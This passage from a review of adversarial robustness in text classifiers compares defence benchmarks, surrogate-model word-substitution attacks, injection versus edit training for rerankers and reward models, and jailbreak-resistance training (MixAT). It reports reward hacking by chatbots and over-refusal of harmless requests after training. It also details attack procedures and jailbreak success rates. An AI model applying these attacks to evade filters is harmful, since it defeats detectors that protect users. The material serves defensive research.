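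### Averages, votes and shared synonyms

The rule about averaging logits had a large effect on the results. A system that classifies 100 variants of a text can instead treat each classification as a vote and return each label's share of the votes as its probability. Suppose an attacker deletes a word from a business story, and the model's confidence in "business" falls from 95% to 70% on every variant. The attacker can see the drop in the averaged logits. But all 100 variants are still classified as "business", so the vote share stays at 100% and the attacker can't tell that the word mattered.

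When no replacement for a word lowers the score, an attack such as TextFooler leaves the word alone and moves on. Li and colleagues measured the consequences on AG News:

| System | Clean accuracy | TextFooler, averaged logits | TextFooler, votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

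With votes, SAFER would have beaten FreeLB++ by 27 points. The version of RanMASK that hides 5% of the words gives the clearest evidence that such gains come from the voting itself. With averaged logits, it was barely harder to fool than undefended BERT, which scored 19.1%. Switching to votes added 47 points without changing the underlying classifier. When RanMASK hides 90% of the words, the masked variants of a text disagree more often, so the attacker learns more from the vote shares and the switch adds only 10 points.

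Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaged logits for testing whether a defence works. Votes can still be useful in practice because they stop unmodified TextFooler attacks. But decision-based attacks don't need the model's scores, and neither do attacks that prepare their texts on other models, such as the one described in *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

It starts with several classifiers of the attacker's own, known as surrogates. For a text X with correct label y, the attack computes a weighted confidence score:

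δ = Σ w_n · (P_n(y | X) − highest P_n(other label | X))

Here P_n is the probability from surrogate n, and w_n is that surrogate's weight. The attack looks for replacements that minimise δ. The attacker can't know which surrogate most resembles the target, so the program repeats the search with several very different sets of weights.

In an invented example, the correct label leads by a margin of 0.5 on one surrogate model and 0.2 on another. Replacing a word changes these margins to 0.1 and 0.3. With weights of 0.9 and 0.4, the weighted sum δ falls from 0.53 to 0.21, so the attack would accept the replacement. With weights of 0.2 and 0.9, δ rises from 0.28 to 0.29, so the attack would try a different word. Different weights can therefore produce different altered texts, and the attack succeeds if any of them fools the target model.

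For each set of weights, the attack works as follows:

1. It deletes each word in turn, as TextFooler does, to estimate how much the word matters.
2. It replaces words with the synonyms that lower δ most, and deliberately changes more words than the final limit allows.
3. It restores original words one at a time, always choosing the one whose return leaves δ lowest, until the text is within the limit.

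The second and third steps compensate for errors in the ranking that arise because a word's importance changes as the attack replaces the words around it. The program then selects the candidates most likely to fool an unknown model. It gives priority to texts for which the surrogates' confidence in the correct label is low and stays low when the text changes slightly, since a text that fools the surrogates only in one exact form may not fool another model.

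Liu and colleagues report that their attack succeeds much more often than earlier attacks of this type on four datasets and two commercial services, from Alibaba and Google. The attack sends only finished texts to the target, so hiding the target's scores behind votes cannot disrupt the search. Testing SAFER's voting version against such an attack would help show how much of its 78.6% is only apparent robustness.

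Defences also score higher when they have access to the attacker's synonym list. On AG News, sharing the list raised SAFER's accuracy from 31.8% to 46.6% under TextFooler and from 41.2% to 55.4% under TextBugger. DNE and ASCC also gained, and with the list all three would have overtaken data augmentation under TextFooler, leaving only FreeLB++ ahead of them. The original papers tested these three defences with the shared list, which is why the defences appeared so strong when they were new.

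### Eight defences against default attacks

Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark used different rules. They attacked every text in each test set with TextFooler and TextBugger, using the TextAttack library's default settings. They compared only defences that need no synonym list and work with any model. They kept PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT from the earlier benchmark and added Flooding-X, two kinds of label smoothing, and the temperature methods TTSO and TTSO++. The benchmark omits RanMASK and FreeLB++, which also meet these criteria.

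The six datasets cover sentiment (SST-2 and MR), paraphrases (MRPC), inference from science texts (SciTail) and commonsense questions (SIQA and CSQA). The following results are for BERT:

| Defence | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | SST-2, TextBugger | MRPC, TextFooler | SciTail, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.54% | 6.59% | 28.08% | 2.32% | 44.45% |
| PGD | 92.64% | 8.73% | 34.27% | 9.86% | 50.19% |
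| FreeLB | 91.98% | 8.57% | 31.80% | 11.48% | 47.04% |
| TAVAT | 92.64% | 10.71% | 34.32% | 8.70% | 52.21% |
| Flooding-X | 89.84% | 11.64% | 30.37% | 7.48% | 49.62% |
| Label smoothing | 91.76% | 12.25% | 39.21% | 6.32% | 48.02% |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.21% | 15.54% | 39.37% | 5.97% | 50.80% |
| TTSO | 91.71% | 41.63% | 50.85% | 41.62% | 52.02% |
| TTSO++ | 91.76% | 43.27% | 53.27% | 42.49% | 54.47% |

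The temperature methods lead by a wide margin on SST-2 and MRPC. However, Wang and Lin did not rescale the outputs to correct for extreme confidence, so the true lead is probably much smaller. On SciTail, TTSO++ was only about two points ahead of TAVAT under TextFooler, but under TextBugger its accuracy was 49.86%, compared with 35.28% for the best method that doesn't use temperature.

PURE, which removes the dominant direction from a text's vectors, can be compared with these defences on MRPC because its developers also ran the default attacks on the whole test set, and their undefended BERT had exactly the same MRPC accuracies as Wang and Lin's. PURE scores 17.22% under TextFooler, higher than any form of adversarial training or label smoothing in the table but far below TTSO++'s unadjusted 42.49%.

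Which attack is stronger depends on the dataset. On SST-2, TextFooler lowered undefended BERT's accuracy far more than TextBugger did, but on SciTail, TextBugger lowered accuracy to 32.22%, compared with 44.45% for TextFooler. A benchmark with only one attack would therefore have been misleading about at least one of these tasks.

Wang and Lin repeated the classification tests with RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, the largest model in the study. TTSO++ again came first in nearly every comparison, while adversarial training was unreliable. Across the four models and four classification datasets, PGD failed to raise accuracy under TextFooler in 7 of 16 cases, and in 5 of these it lowered it. DeBERTa's accuracy on MR, for example, fell from 9.94% to 5.35%. Label smoothing was more useful for the newer models than for BERT. On SST-2, it raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 8.57% to 22.24%.

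The defences differed little on the commonsense questions, which were tested with RoBERTa. On SIQA, which asks about social situations and offers three answers per question, TextFooler lowered undefended accuracy from 71.24% to 57.98%. Accuracy under attack was 59.01% with FreeLB and 63.01% with TTSO++. On CSQA, which offers five answers per question, accuracy under attack was 48.24% without a defence, 48.73% with FreeLB and 50.89% with TTSO++. The CSQA differences could be due to chance, since the test had only 1,221 questions.

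The attack may have been too weak to show differences between the defences. TextFooler made about 16 queries per question on SIQA and 12 on CSQA, compared with 89 per sentence on SST-2. In the PURE experiments, TextFooler reduced undefended accuracy on two sets of commonsense questions to less than 4%. The SIQA and CSQA results are therefore poor evidence that question answering is naturally more robust than sentiment classification.

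### Computing costs

Wang and Lin also timed the training of RoBERTa on three of the datasets. PGD took between 4.1 and 10.2 times as long as ordinary training, TAVAT 2.6 to 4.2 times and FreeLB 2.2 to 3.1 times. None of the other methods took more than 1.3 times as long, and TTSO++ took 1.1 times as long on all three datasets. FreeLB's shorter training time than PGD's is surprising, because both ran five search steps and each step needs its own pass through the model. Wang and Lin don't explain the difference.

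Training with FreeLB++ takes about as long as with PGD at its slowest, judging by the DiffuseDef experiments, but the finished model classifies texts as fast as an ordinary one. SAFER and RanMASK instead slow down classification. In the 2021 benchmark, they had to run BERT 100 times to classify each news story, which a comparison of training times would miss.

### Why the benchmarks disagree about adversarial training

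FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler by 12.5 points on AG News and 19.1 points on IMDB in the 2021 benchmark, but by only 2 points on SST-2 in the 2025 one. Li and colleagues concluded that adversarial training was still the most effective defence, while Wang and Lin call its cost impractical for large-scale training, given its slight gains. The tests differ in several ways:

| Setting | 2021 benchmark | 2025 benchmark |
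|---|---|---|
| Texts | News stories and long film reviews | Mostly single sentences and sentence pairs |
| Words the attacker may replace | At most 30% or 10% | No fixed share |
| Queries the attacker may make | At most 50 per word | No limit stated |
| Texts attacked | 1,000 per dataset | Whole test sets |
| Search steps in adversarial training | Up to 30 | 5 |

No experiment has changed these settings one at a time between the two benchmarks, so any explanation of the gap is partly inference. The number of search steps is the easiest setting to check, because Li and colleagues varied it on AG News. Accuracy under attack peaked at about 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD without a size limit, while Wang and Lin used five.

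The two benchmarks may have used different step sizes. Li and colleagues report the number of steps (30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB), which they call the "step size", but not the size of each step. Wang and Lin took their settings from the software library that accompanies the 2021 benchmark, so both benchmarks plausibly used steps of 0.03. If so, the perturbations in FreeLB++ could have been almost five times as large as those in the 2025 tests.

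A shorter search cannot explain the whole gap, though. In one 2021 experiment, Li and colleagues limited FreeLB's perturbations to a length of 0.01, far less than Wang and Lin's settings allowed. Accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was still 30.5%, more than 11 points above undefended BERT. FreeLB did fairly well with these small perturbations and poorly with the larger ones in 2025, so the attack or the texts must account for much of the difference.

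The limits on the attacker are a likely cause. Suppose adversarial training forces an attacker to replace eight words in a 20-word sentence instead of four. With a 30% limit on replaced words, the attacker has to stop after six, and the defence counts as successful. Without the limit, the attacker replaces two more words and succeeds. Some of Wang and Lin's figures fit this explanation. On MRPC, TextFooler needed an average of 212 queries against FreeLB, compared with 124 against undefended BERT, but it still reduced accuracy to 11.48%.

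The effect of text length is harder to judge. Li and colleagues suggest that long texts are easier to attack because they offer more combinations of replacements, so the short sentences in the 2025 benchmark should have been easier to defend. But a short review may depend on one or two words, so a single well-chosen replacement can be enough for an attack to succeed. The tasks also differ greatly. Under the same attack, undefended BERT scored 44.45% on SciTail and 2.32% on MRPC, although both consist of sentence pairs.

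Running FreeLB++ with 30 steps against an unlimited TextFooler on SST-2 would help distinguish between these explanations. Until someone runs that test, the 2021 figures are the better guide for attackers who must leave most of a text unchanged, for example to keep it convincing to human readers, and the 2025 figures are better for attackers who only have to get past an automatic filter.

### Large language models without a defence

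Neither benchmark includes generative models, which Wang and Lin excluded mainly because of their lower clean accuracy. With no examples in the prompt, Llama3-8B classified 89.46% of SST-2 sentences and 76.90% of MRPC pairs correctly, compared with 91.54% and 84.40% for BERT. But they also report results from another study, in which ChatGPT-3.5 reached 98% on SST-2 when given five examples, more than any of the encoders. Low clean accuracy therefore doesn't justify excluding stronger language models.

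Many tests of larger models reuse texts that fooled other models. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for evaluating language models, includes 576 items from the Adversarial GLUE benchmark. They cover sentiment, inference, paraphrases and whether a sentence answers a question. TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack and other word-level attacks produced some of the items, paraphrasing programs produced others, and people wrote the rest to be deliberately difficult. The model receives an instruction and a text, and its score is the share of labels it gets right.

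Adversarial GLUE is a fairly easy test of whether larger language models can resist a real attacker. According to the survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), it focused on models such as BERT and DeBERTa and left out larger ones. Jin and colleagues found with TextFooler that texts that fool one model often don't fool another. A high score may therefore mean only that a larger model has different weaknesses from BERT.

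A low score can also be misleading, because some of the altered texts are hard for people too. One input from the sentiment task begins "This casting travesty transcends our preconceived vision", and a human reader could reasonably be unsure how to label it.

A newer version, Adversarial GLUE++, comes closer to attacking generative models directly. Its designers ran five word-level attacks on Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-13B and StableVicuna-13B, using the probabilities these models assigned to the possible labels. Other models tested on it, which the survey says include GPT-4, are again given texts prepared in advance.

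An attack can do far more damage when it searches for new changes against the model itself. Charmer, the character-level attack that broke the robust encodings, fooled Llama 2-Chat 7B in more than 95% of its attempts on SST-2. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) presents attacks in which language models work together to rewrite a text so that it deceives the target but still sounds natural and stays close to the original meaning. It tests them against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on four sensitive classification tasks, and reports that the rewritten texts also fool other models. Such rewrites could be harder to detect than the clumsy synonyms that TextFooler often chooses.

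*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash on legal exam questions altered by a simpler kind of word substitution. It replaced words with alternatives that BERT models for each language predicted from the context. Both Gemini models did significantly worse on the altered questions, particularly when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Gemini 2.5 Flash still performed relatively well on the multiple-choice questions.

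The procedure, as the paper describes it, does not use Gemini's answers to decide which words to replace. A search guided by those answers would probably have lowered accuracy further. However, some of the lost accuracy may come from replacements that change the correct answer. In a legal question, replacing "may" with "must" or "tenant" with "owner" can do this, and a BERT model that fills in plausible words cannot prevent it.

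GPT-5 is the newest model with a measured result here. Its accuracy in sentiment classification fell from 93.0% to 47.5% in *Semantics as a Shield* (2025), but that attack added a suffix to the text instead of editing its words. GPT-5 and the Gemini models date from 2025 or earlier, so their results are only weak evidence about the models that have since replaced them.

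## Whether protection against one attack carries over to another

Both benchmarks use attacks that edit words, so they do not show whether a defence against synonym swaps also works against inserted sentences. Finding out means training a model against one kind of attack and testing it against others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) did this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, using three kinds of model that score texts instead of labelling them.

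### Why scoring models give a clear test

A dense retriever turns a query and each passage in a collection into vectors, and scores each passage by the cosine similarity between its vector and the query's. A reranker processes the query and one passage together to score the passage's relevance, and search systems use these scores to reorder the retriever's best results. A reward model scores a chatbot's response to a prompt, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. Tamber and colleagues built their retriever from BERT-base, their reranker from Qwen3-0.6B and their main reward model from Llama-3.2-3B.

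Ranking errors are easier to verify than classification errors, which often need a human reader to confirm them. A passage about trees should not rank first for a query about whether caffeine is a narcotic, no matter how many of its words an attacker has garbled. The attacker also doesn't have to preserve the passage's meaning, so the edits can be much cruder than TextFooler's.

The test is imperfect because enough replacements could make an irrelevant passage relevant. In one of the paper's examples, 113 replacements turn the end of the tree passage into confused sentences about rats craving coffee. The result still doesn't answer the query, but it is closer to its topic.

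Rerankers and natural language inference models both process two texts together, so they could plausibly share weaknesses. However, the success rates of attacks on rerankers do not carry over to classification. In their sentence injection tests, Tamber and colleagues count any rise in the reranker's score as a success, even if the ranking stays the same. An edit that raises a score slightly may not be enough to push a classifier across the boundary between two labels.

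### Training against one attack at a time

Three of the five training methods alter each training text in a single step. Rudimentary training makes simple edits, such as deleting a character or swapping two words. HotFlip training uses gradients to choose a token replacement that should raise the score. Injection training adds an unrelated sentence. All three methods then add a penalty to the loss if the alteration raised the score:

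w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

Here s(x) is the score of the original text, s(x′) is the score of the altered text, and w is the strength of the training. If an edit raises the score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w, but if it lowers the score to 1.7, there is no penalty. For retrievers and rerankers, injection training also inserts the query into irrelevant passages and penalises the model if an altered passage outscores a relevant one.

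PGD training shifts the word vectors as described earlier, but with only one gradient step. In paraphrase training, a language model rewrites each text, and the penalty is the squared difference between the scores of the original and the rewrite.

For each method, Tamber and colleagues trained models at three strengths by varying w or, for PGD, the size limit ε. They chose the medium strength to minimise loss on separate validation data.

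### The attacks and their search budget

The edit attacks start from an irrelevant passage or an inferior response. At each step, the program creates 16 variants of each of the 16 texts it has kept, scores all 256 and keeps the best 16. It stops when the passage ranks first or the response outscores a better one, or after 512 steps. It can therefore score up to 131,072 variants per text, about 60 times the 2,200 queries that the 2021 benchmark allowed for an average news story. The edits are either rudimentary changes, HotFlip replacements or replacements proposed by a masked language model (MLM).

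A smaller search budget would have made the defences look much more effective. With 8 versions, 8 variants of each and at most 128 steps, the attack succeeded in 9.28% of cases against a retriever with the strongest rudimentary training, compared with 72.16% against one without the training. With the full budget, the rates were 78.01% and 99.66%. Tamber and colleagues therefore also report the average number of steps, counting a failed attack as 512 steps.

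The injection attacks insert text without a search. For each relevant passage or preferred response, a program creates 200 versions containing unrelated sentences from Wikipedia or web passages. It inserts half of the sentences at the start, middle or end, and a language model blends the other half into the text. Query injection places the query in an irrelevant passage and succeeds if that passage then ranks first.

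### How to read the rank correlations

Tamber and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, to test whether robustness increases with training strength. The coefficient runs from −1, when one quantity always falls as the other rises, to 1, when both always rise together. For edit attacks, they correlate training strength with the number of steps an attack needs, so a positive ρ means that stronger training goes with more robustness. For injection attacks, they use the attack success rate instead, so a negative ρ means the same.

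For the reranker, the correlation between the strength of rudimentary training and the number of steps was 0.94 for rudimentary edits and 0.81 for HotFlip replacements. For sentence injection it was 0.32, which means stronger training tended to make these attacks more successful.

The correlation does not measure how large an effect is. Rudimentary training of the retriever had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of rudimentary edits needed, yet 78% of these attacks still succeeded at the highest strength. Injection training of the reranker had a correlation of only −0.76 with sentence injection, although the success rate fell from 21.1% to below 0.5% at every strength. The strongest setting did slightly worse than the medium one, which weakens the correlation even when both settings work well.

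### Edits and injections need different training

The following table shows attack success rates against the reranker after medium-strength training, with the average number of steps in brackets:

| Training | Sentence injection | Query injection | Rudimentary edits | HotFlip replacements | MLM replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1% | 3.08% | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) |
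| Rudimentary | 23.0% | 3.05% | 75.6% (270) | 95.2% (106) | 90.7% (115) |
| HotFlip | 21.8% | 2.96% | 85.2% (202) | 88.3% (178) | 91.4% (111) |
| PGD | 20.1% | 3.29% | 91.1% (168) | 97.6% (76) | 94.9% (91) |
| Injection | 0.20% | 0.03% | 96.2% (112) | 100% (52) | 95.9% (82) |
| Paraphrase | 21.1% | 2.57% | 95.9% (114) | 98.3% (55) | 94.5% (88) |
| Combined | 0.32% | 0.03% | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) |

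Injection training stopped almost all injection attacks but made all three edit attacks slightly easier. HotFlip and PGD training made edit attacks harder but hardly affected sentence injection. This fits Jia and Liang's distinction between reacting too strongly to small changes and failing to notice that added text is irrelevant.

Protection carried over much better from one kind of edit to another. Rudimentary training creates its edits without gradients, yet it raised the average number of steps for HotFlip attacks from 62 to 106. It also made MLM replacements slightly harder than HotFlip training did.

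Results for the retriever were similar. Injection training reduced the success rate of sentence injection from 31.2% to 10.2%, while HotFlip training reduced it only to 30.2% and PGD training to 28.2%. Injection training hardly changed the number of edits needed to fool the retriever.

The reward model was an exception. Injection training reduced the success of sentence injection from 2.33% to 0.03%, and it also raised the average number of steps from 98 to 163 for rudimentary edits, from 94 to 142 for HotFlip and from 49 to 74 for MLM replacements. These gains are larger than PGD's. But every training method made edit attacks on the reward model harder, including paraphrase training, which raised the average for rudimentary edits to 128, so part of the benefit may come from something the methods share. Tamber and colleagues do not explain the exception.

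Paraphrase training had weak and inconsistent effects overall. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had better results with reward models in *reWordBench*. They also trained models to give paraphrases similar scores, and found that this improved robustness to other kinds of transformation. Their transformations preserve the meaning of a response or the correct ranking, whereas Tamber and colleagues searched for any edits that fooled the model. Training on paraphrases may help models handle ordinary variation in wording without stopping a determined attacker.

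### Training against several attacks at once

Tamber and colleagues then combined all the methods except paraphrase training. They applied PGD to every text, along with one randomly chosen alteration: a rudimentary edit, a HotFlip replacement or an injection. For the reranker, this reduced the success rate of sentence injection to 0.32% and raised the average number of steps for rudimentary edits from 122 to 273.

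The combination did not reduce performance on ordinary data much, if at all. The average ranking score on 12 search datasets rose from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker and from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever. The reward model's average accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

Training against a single attack still worked better than combined training in some cases. HotFlip attacks needed an average of 178 steps against the HotFlip-trained reranker, but only 151 against the reranker with combined training. Injection training was also slightly more effective against sentence injection, for both the reranker and the retriever.

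These comparisons use medium-strength training, but specialised methods have a larger advantage when trained at higher strength. At its highest strength, rudimentary training of the reranker raised the average to 450 steps for rudimentary edits, 168 for HotFlip and 138 for MLM replacements, more than combined training in each case. Its averages were also higher than the combination's on the retriever and the reward model. However, sentence injection succeeded against that reranker in 23.4% of cases. The main benefit of combining the methods is therefore that one model resists both edits and injections. Stronger combined training might match rudimentary training on edits, but the paper's attack results for combined training cover only medium strength.

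Most edit attacks still succeeded eventually. Against the combined models, rudimentary edits succeeded in 93.5% of cases for the retriever, 80.8% for the reranker and 62.7% for the reward model, while MLM replacements succeeded in at least 92% for all three. Extra steps help protect a service that limits queries, but an attacker with a copy of the model can keep searching.

Reward models also face a kind of adaptive attack in normal use. A chatbot trained to raise its reward can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, a problem called reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots based on Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary reward models and with ones that had undergone combined training. Under the stronger of two penalties for drifting from the original chatbot, an AI judge preferred the chatbot trained with the medium-strength combined reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the one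 trained with the ordinary reward model in 39.9%, with the rest tied. Chatbots trained with the more robust reward models also tended to drift less, which is consistent with reduced reward hacking.

### The same limits in classifiers

Later evidence from classifiers supports the division between edits and injections. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) tested Laya, an open encoder with 421 million parameters. Laya receives a text, a question and several named options, and gives each option a probability. Khan and P trained copies of it on the same 2,818 examples plus 761 extra ones, which were unaltered repeats for the control copy and contained either one kind of attack or a mixture of four for the others.

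The table shows how the training changed the success of attacks it did not include. An injected sentence succeeds if the model chooses the attacker's option. A character trick, such as adding accents or invisible symbols, succeeds if it changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

| Attack added to training | New injected sentences | New character tricks |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 34.3% | 34.7% |
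| Commands to choose an option | −30.0 points | −2.2 points |
| Labels naming an option | −29.1 points | −1.0 points |
| Typos, look-alike letters and other character noise | −4.5 points | −3.7 points |
| Neutral filler text | −15.8 points | −1.8 points |
| All four | −30.0 points | −3.0 points |

Training on commands protected the model against new wordings and even against false claims that a reviewer had confirmed the answer. Khan and P conclude that the protection carries over because these attacks share a general form, a sentence in the text that names an option. That cannot be the whole explanation, because training on neutral filler, which contains no instruction, gave about half the protection. The model may also have learned to give less weight to added text.

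Training on character noise reduced the success of attacks using that same noise by only 5.8 points. The damage from character attacks closely followed the increase in the number of tokens, with a correlation of 0.96 in an earlier version of the model. Inserting invisible spaces after every character eliminated 72% of that version's correct answers. A few noisy examples seem unlikely to prepare a model for text that its tokeniser has split into so many pieces.

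Cleaning the text first had different strengths from training. Khan and P wrote a program that removes suspicious phrases and characters, basing it only on the four attack types from the training experiment. On the earlier version, it reduced the success rate of new character tricks from 34.9% to 23.7%, a much larger gain than training achieved. But it reduced the success rate of new injected sentences only from 36.8% to 27.0%, because new wordings were often not on its list of phrases.

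Even training on all four attacks, which gave broad protection, was much less effective against an attacker who could try many texts. New injection texts succeeded in 5.3% of cases on average, but an attacker who could try 34 of them on each item succeeded in 57.9%. The experiment used synthetic data and handwritten attacks, with one training run for each defence, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

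Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, found a similar limit within character-level attacks. Their adversarial training protected spam filters almost completely against new attacks of the same class, but left a substantial gap against homoglyphs, which are near-identical letters from other alphabets. Before this training, their BERT filter detected 96.9% of spam messages with inserted letters but only 41.3% of those with homoglyphs. Successful transfer between ordinary typos is therefore weak evidence that protection carries over, because the filter made few errors on them to begin with.

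The gap matters in practice because Salman and colleagues confirmed that homoglyphs arrive intact on real phones. They took the messages for adversarial training from their test set. If any of these were also among the 300 messages used to test the attacks, the results would overstate the training's benefit.

Protection can also weaken when the attacker's tokens appear in a different part of the text. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, training against GCG's added tokens also protected classifiers of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. Larger models kept more of their protection than smaller ones when the tokens were moved, but no model was well protected when the tokens came at the start of the text instead of the end.

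### Paraphrases and added tokens in generative models

Jailbreaks are a further test, although the attacker wants a harmful answer instead of a wrong label. In *MixAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) trained generative models to refuse harmful requests under several kinds of attack. Their method first paraphrases a request, then searches for a harmful perturbation of the paraphrase's word vectors. In half of the training batches, it perturbs the original request instead. A simpler variant, DualAT, trains on paraphrases and perturbed vectors separately.

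The next table gives attack success rates against Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. PAP paraphrases a request, and PAIR rewrites it repeatedly. The last column counts a request as a success if any attack in the full test succeeded on it, including four attacks not shown here.

| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
| GCG | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
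| Perturbed vectors | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| DualAT | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| MixAT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training against GCG stopped GCG but left the model vulnerable to paraphrases, while training on paraphrases left it vulnerable to GCG. Most of the improvement in the last column comes from training on both paraphrases and perturbed vectors, since DualAT, which does this, already reduced the rate to 22.5%. MixAT also perturbs the paraphrases themselves, and its further improvement was three requests out of 40, which could be due to chance. That is less likely because MixAT also did better on Llama-3-8B, with a rate of 25.0% compared with 37.5% for DualAT.

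Adding GCG to MixAT's training closed most of the remaining gap but increased the training time on one GPU from about 2 hours to 16. The broader protection also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Zephyr-7B answered 98.8% of 250 harmless requests before training, 74.0% after MixAT and 56.4% when the training included GCG. For Llama-3-8B, MixAT reduced the share from 98.0% to 40.0%, so some of the model's resistance to attacks may reflect a greater tendency to refuse.

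## Running several defences together

Training one model against several attacks can give it part of the protection that training against each attack alone would provide. A developer can also keep the defences separate, run them on the same text and combine their outputs. Combining them helps only if they fail on different texts. Suppose three classifiers each get 20% of attacked texts wrong. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong on 3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the texts, so a majority vote roughly halves the error rate. If they all fail on the same texts, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time. An attacker who can query the complete system will look for texts that most of the classifiers get wrong.

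### Votes among similar models

Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, trained ten recurrent classifiers with word vectors of different lengths, from 100 to 1,100 numbers per word. They attacked each classifier with a method based on TextFooler, then tested the resulting texts on the others. On IMDB film reviews, a classifier correctly classified only 22% to 33% of the texts made to fool it, but 68% to 86% of those made to fool another classifier.

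In tests by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, majority votes of three or five classifiers scored between 64% and 86%, about the same as a single classifier that the attacker had not targeted. On the texts written against the 100-number classifier, the votes scored 65% and 68%, while each of the other nine classifiers scored at least 69% alone. The researchers did not attack the vote itself, so their results mostly confirm that adversarial texts often fail against a model they were not made for.

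Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *SHIELD*, attacked complete ensembles. They averaged the outputs of five recurrent networks and ran TextFooler, PWWS and the character-level attack DeepWordBug on three datasets. Average accuracy under attack was 24%, compared with 27% for a single network. Ensembles of convolutional networks did better in some tests, such as one on clickbait headlines, where accuracy under PWWS rose from 57% to 78%. Five networks trained on the same data for the same task can easily share weaknesses, so adding more doesn't reliably make an attack harder.

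### SHIELD's randomly weighted heads

Le and colleagues' defence, SHIELD, needs only one large model. It replaces the model's last layer with five small networks, called heads, which each compute logits for the possible labels from the same text vector. For BERT, this increases the number of parameters by 8.3%, whereas an ordinary ensemble of five would need four more copies of the model.

Training makes the heads differ in two ways. An automatic search gives each head one, two or three hidden layers, and an extra term in the loss rewards heads whose outputs depend on different words. The system then combines their logits ỹ_j as

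ŷ = (1/K) Σ α_j · w_j · ỹ_j, with α = softmax((w + g) / τ).

Here K is the number of heads, and w_j is a weight that a small trained layer calculates from the text. The vector g is random noise drawn again for each query, and τ is a temperature. A low τ gives nearly all the influence to one head.

Suppose two heads have weights of 1.2 and 1.0, and τ is 0.1. Without noise, the first head gets 88% of α. If the noise adds 0.1 to the first weight and 0.5 to the second, the second head gets 88% instead. An attacker who deletes a word and sees the model's confidence change therefore can't tell whether the deletion or the switch between heads caused it.

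The table shows accuracy under attack on the MR film review sentences, before and after adding SHIELD:

| Attack (type) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (character) | 27% → 42% | 16% → 55% |
| TextFooler (word) | 8% → 26% | 5% → 39% |
| PWWS (word) | 14% → 35% | 15% → 45% |
| BERT-Attack (word) | 4% → 17% | 3% → 23% |
| PSO (word) | 14% → 12% | 7% → 15% |
| SCPNA (sentence) | 27% → 24% | 27% → 28% |

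Performance on clean text hardly changed. The lack of improvement against SCPNA fits SHIELD's design, since SCPNA paraphrases sentences using fixed templates and, unlike the other attacks in the study, does not search step by step, so SHIELD has little to disrupt. Results against SCPNA were also weak on the other datasets, except that the accuracy of a recurrent network for detecting hate speech rose from 51% to 72%.

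Randomness alone does not explain the gains. In the ablation test on the MR sentences, RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 6% with neither random weights nor specialised heads, 13% with random weights alone, 7% with specialised heads alone and 39% with both. Random switching seems to obstruct the attacker's search only when the heads' outputs differ noticeably.

Even so, much of this protection may be only apparent robustness, because SHIELD is designed to mislead the attacker's search. Le and colleagues did not test an attacker who averages the answers to repeated queries. They also chose the temperature for each dataset by testing SHIELD against TextFooler and DeepWordBug on validation data, which favours SHIELD in comparisons using those two attacks.

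### Rewriting a text for five detectors

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines several models with several versions of each text to detect hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. A Llama model receives the text with a warning that someone may have altered it, and writes several new versions with the same meaning. Five detectors (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) then estimate the probability that each version is harmful, and the system averages the results.

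An altered spelling or a carefully chosen synonym is unlikely to survive every rewrite. Chai and colleagues support this argument with a lower bound on the probability that a single detector classifies a text correctly after averaging over N rewrites and the text itself:

P(correct) ≥ 1 − σ² / ((N + 1) · δ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the detector's output across versions of the text, and δ is the distance between its expected output and the decision threshold. With σ = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the bound is negative for a single text, so it guarantees nothing. Adding nine rewrites raises it to 77.5%.

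The bound holds only if the errors on different versions are unrelated and the expected output is on the correct side of the threshold. If every pair of outputs from the ten versions has a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance by less than half, and the bound is negative again. Versions written by one model from the same altered text could well share errors, particularly if the attack has changed how the text expresses its meaning.

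The following attack success rates are for PHEME, a set of tweets that journalists labelled as rumours or non-rumours. They are the share of adversarial texts that the system misclassified.

| System | DeepWordBug (character) | TFAdjusted (word) | TREPAT (sentence) | ExplainDrive (several levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 56.86% | 58.28% | 43.60% | 74.95% |
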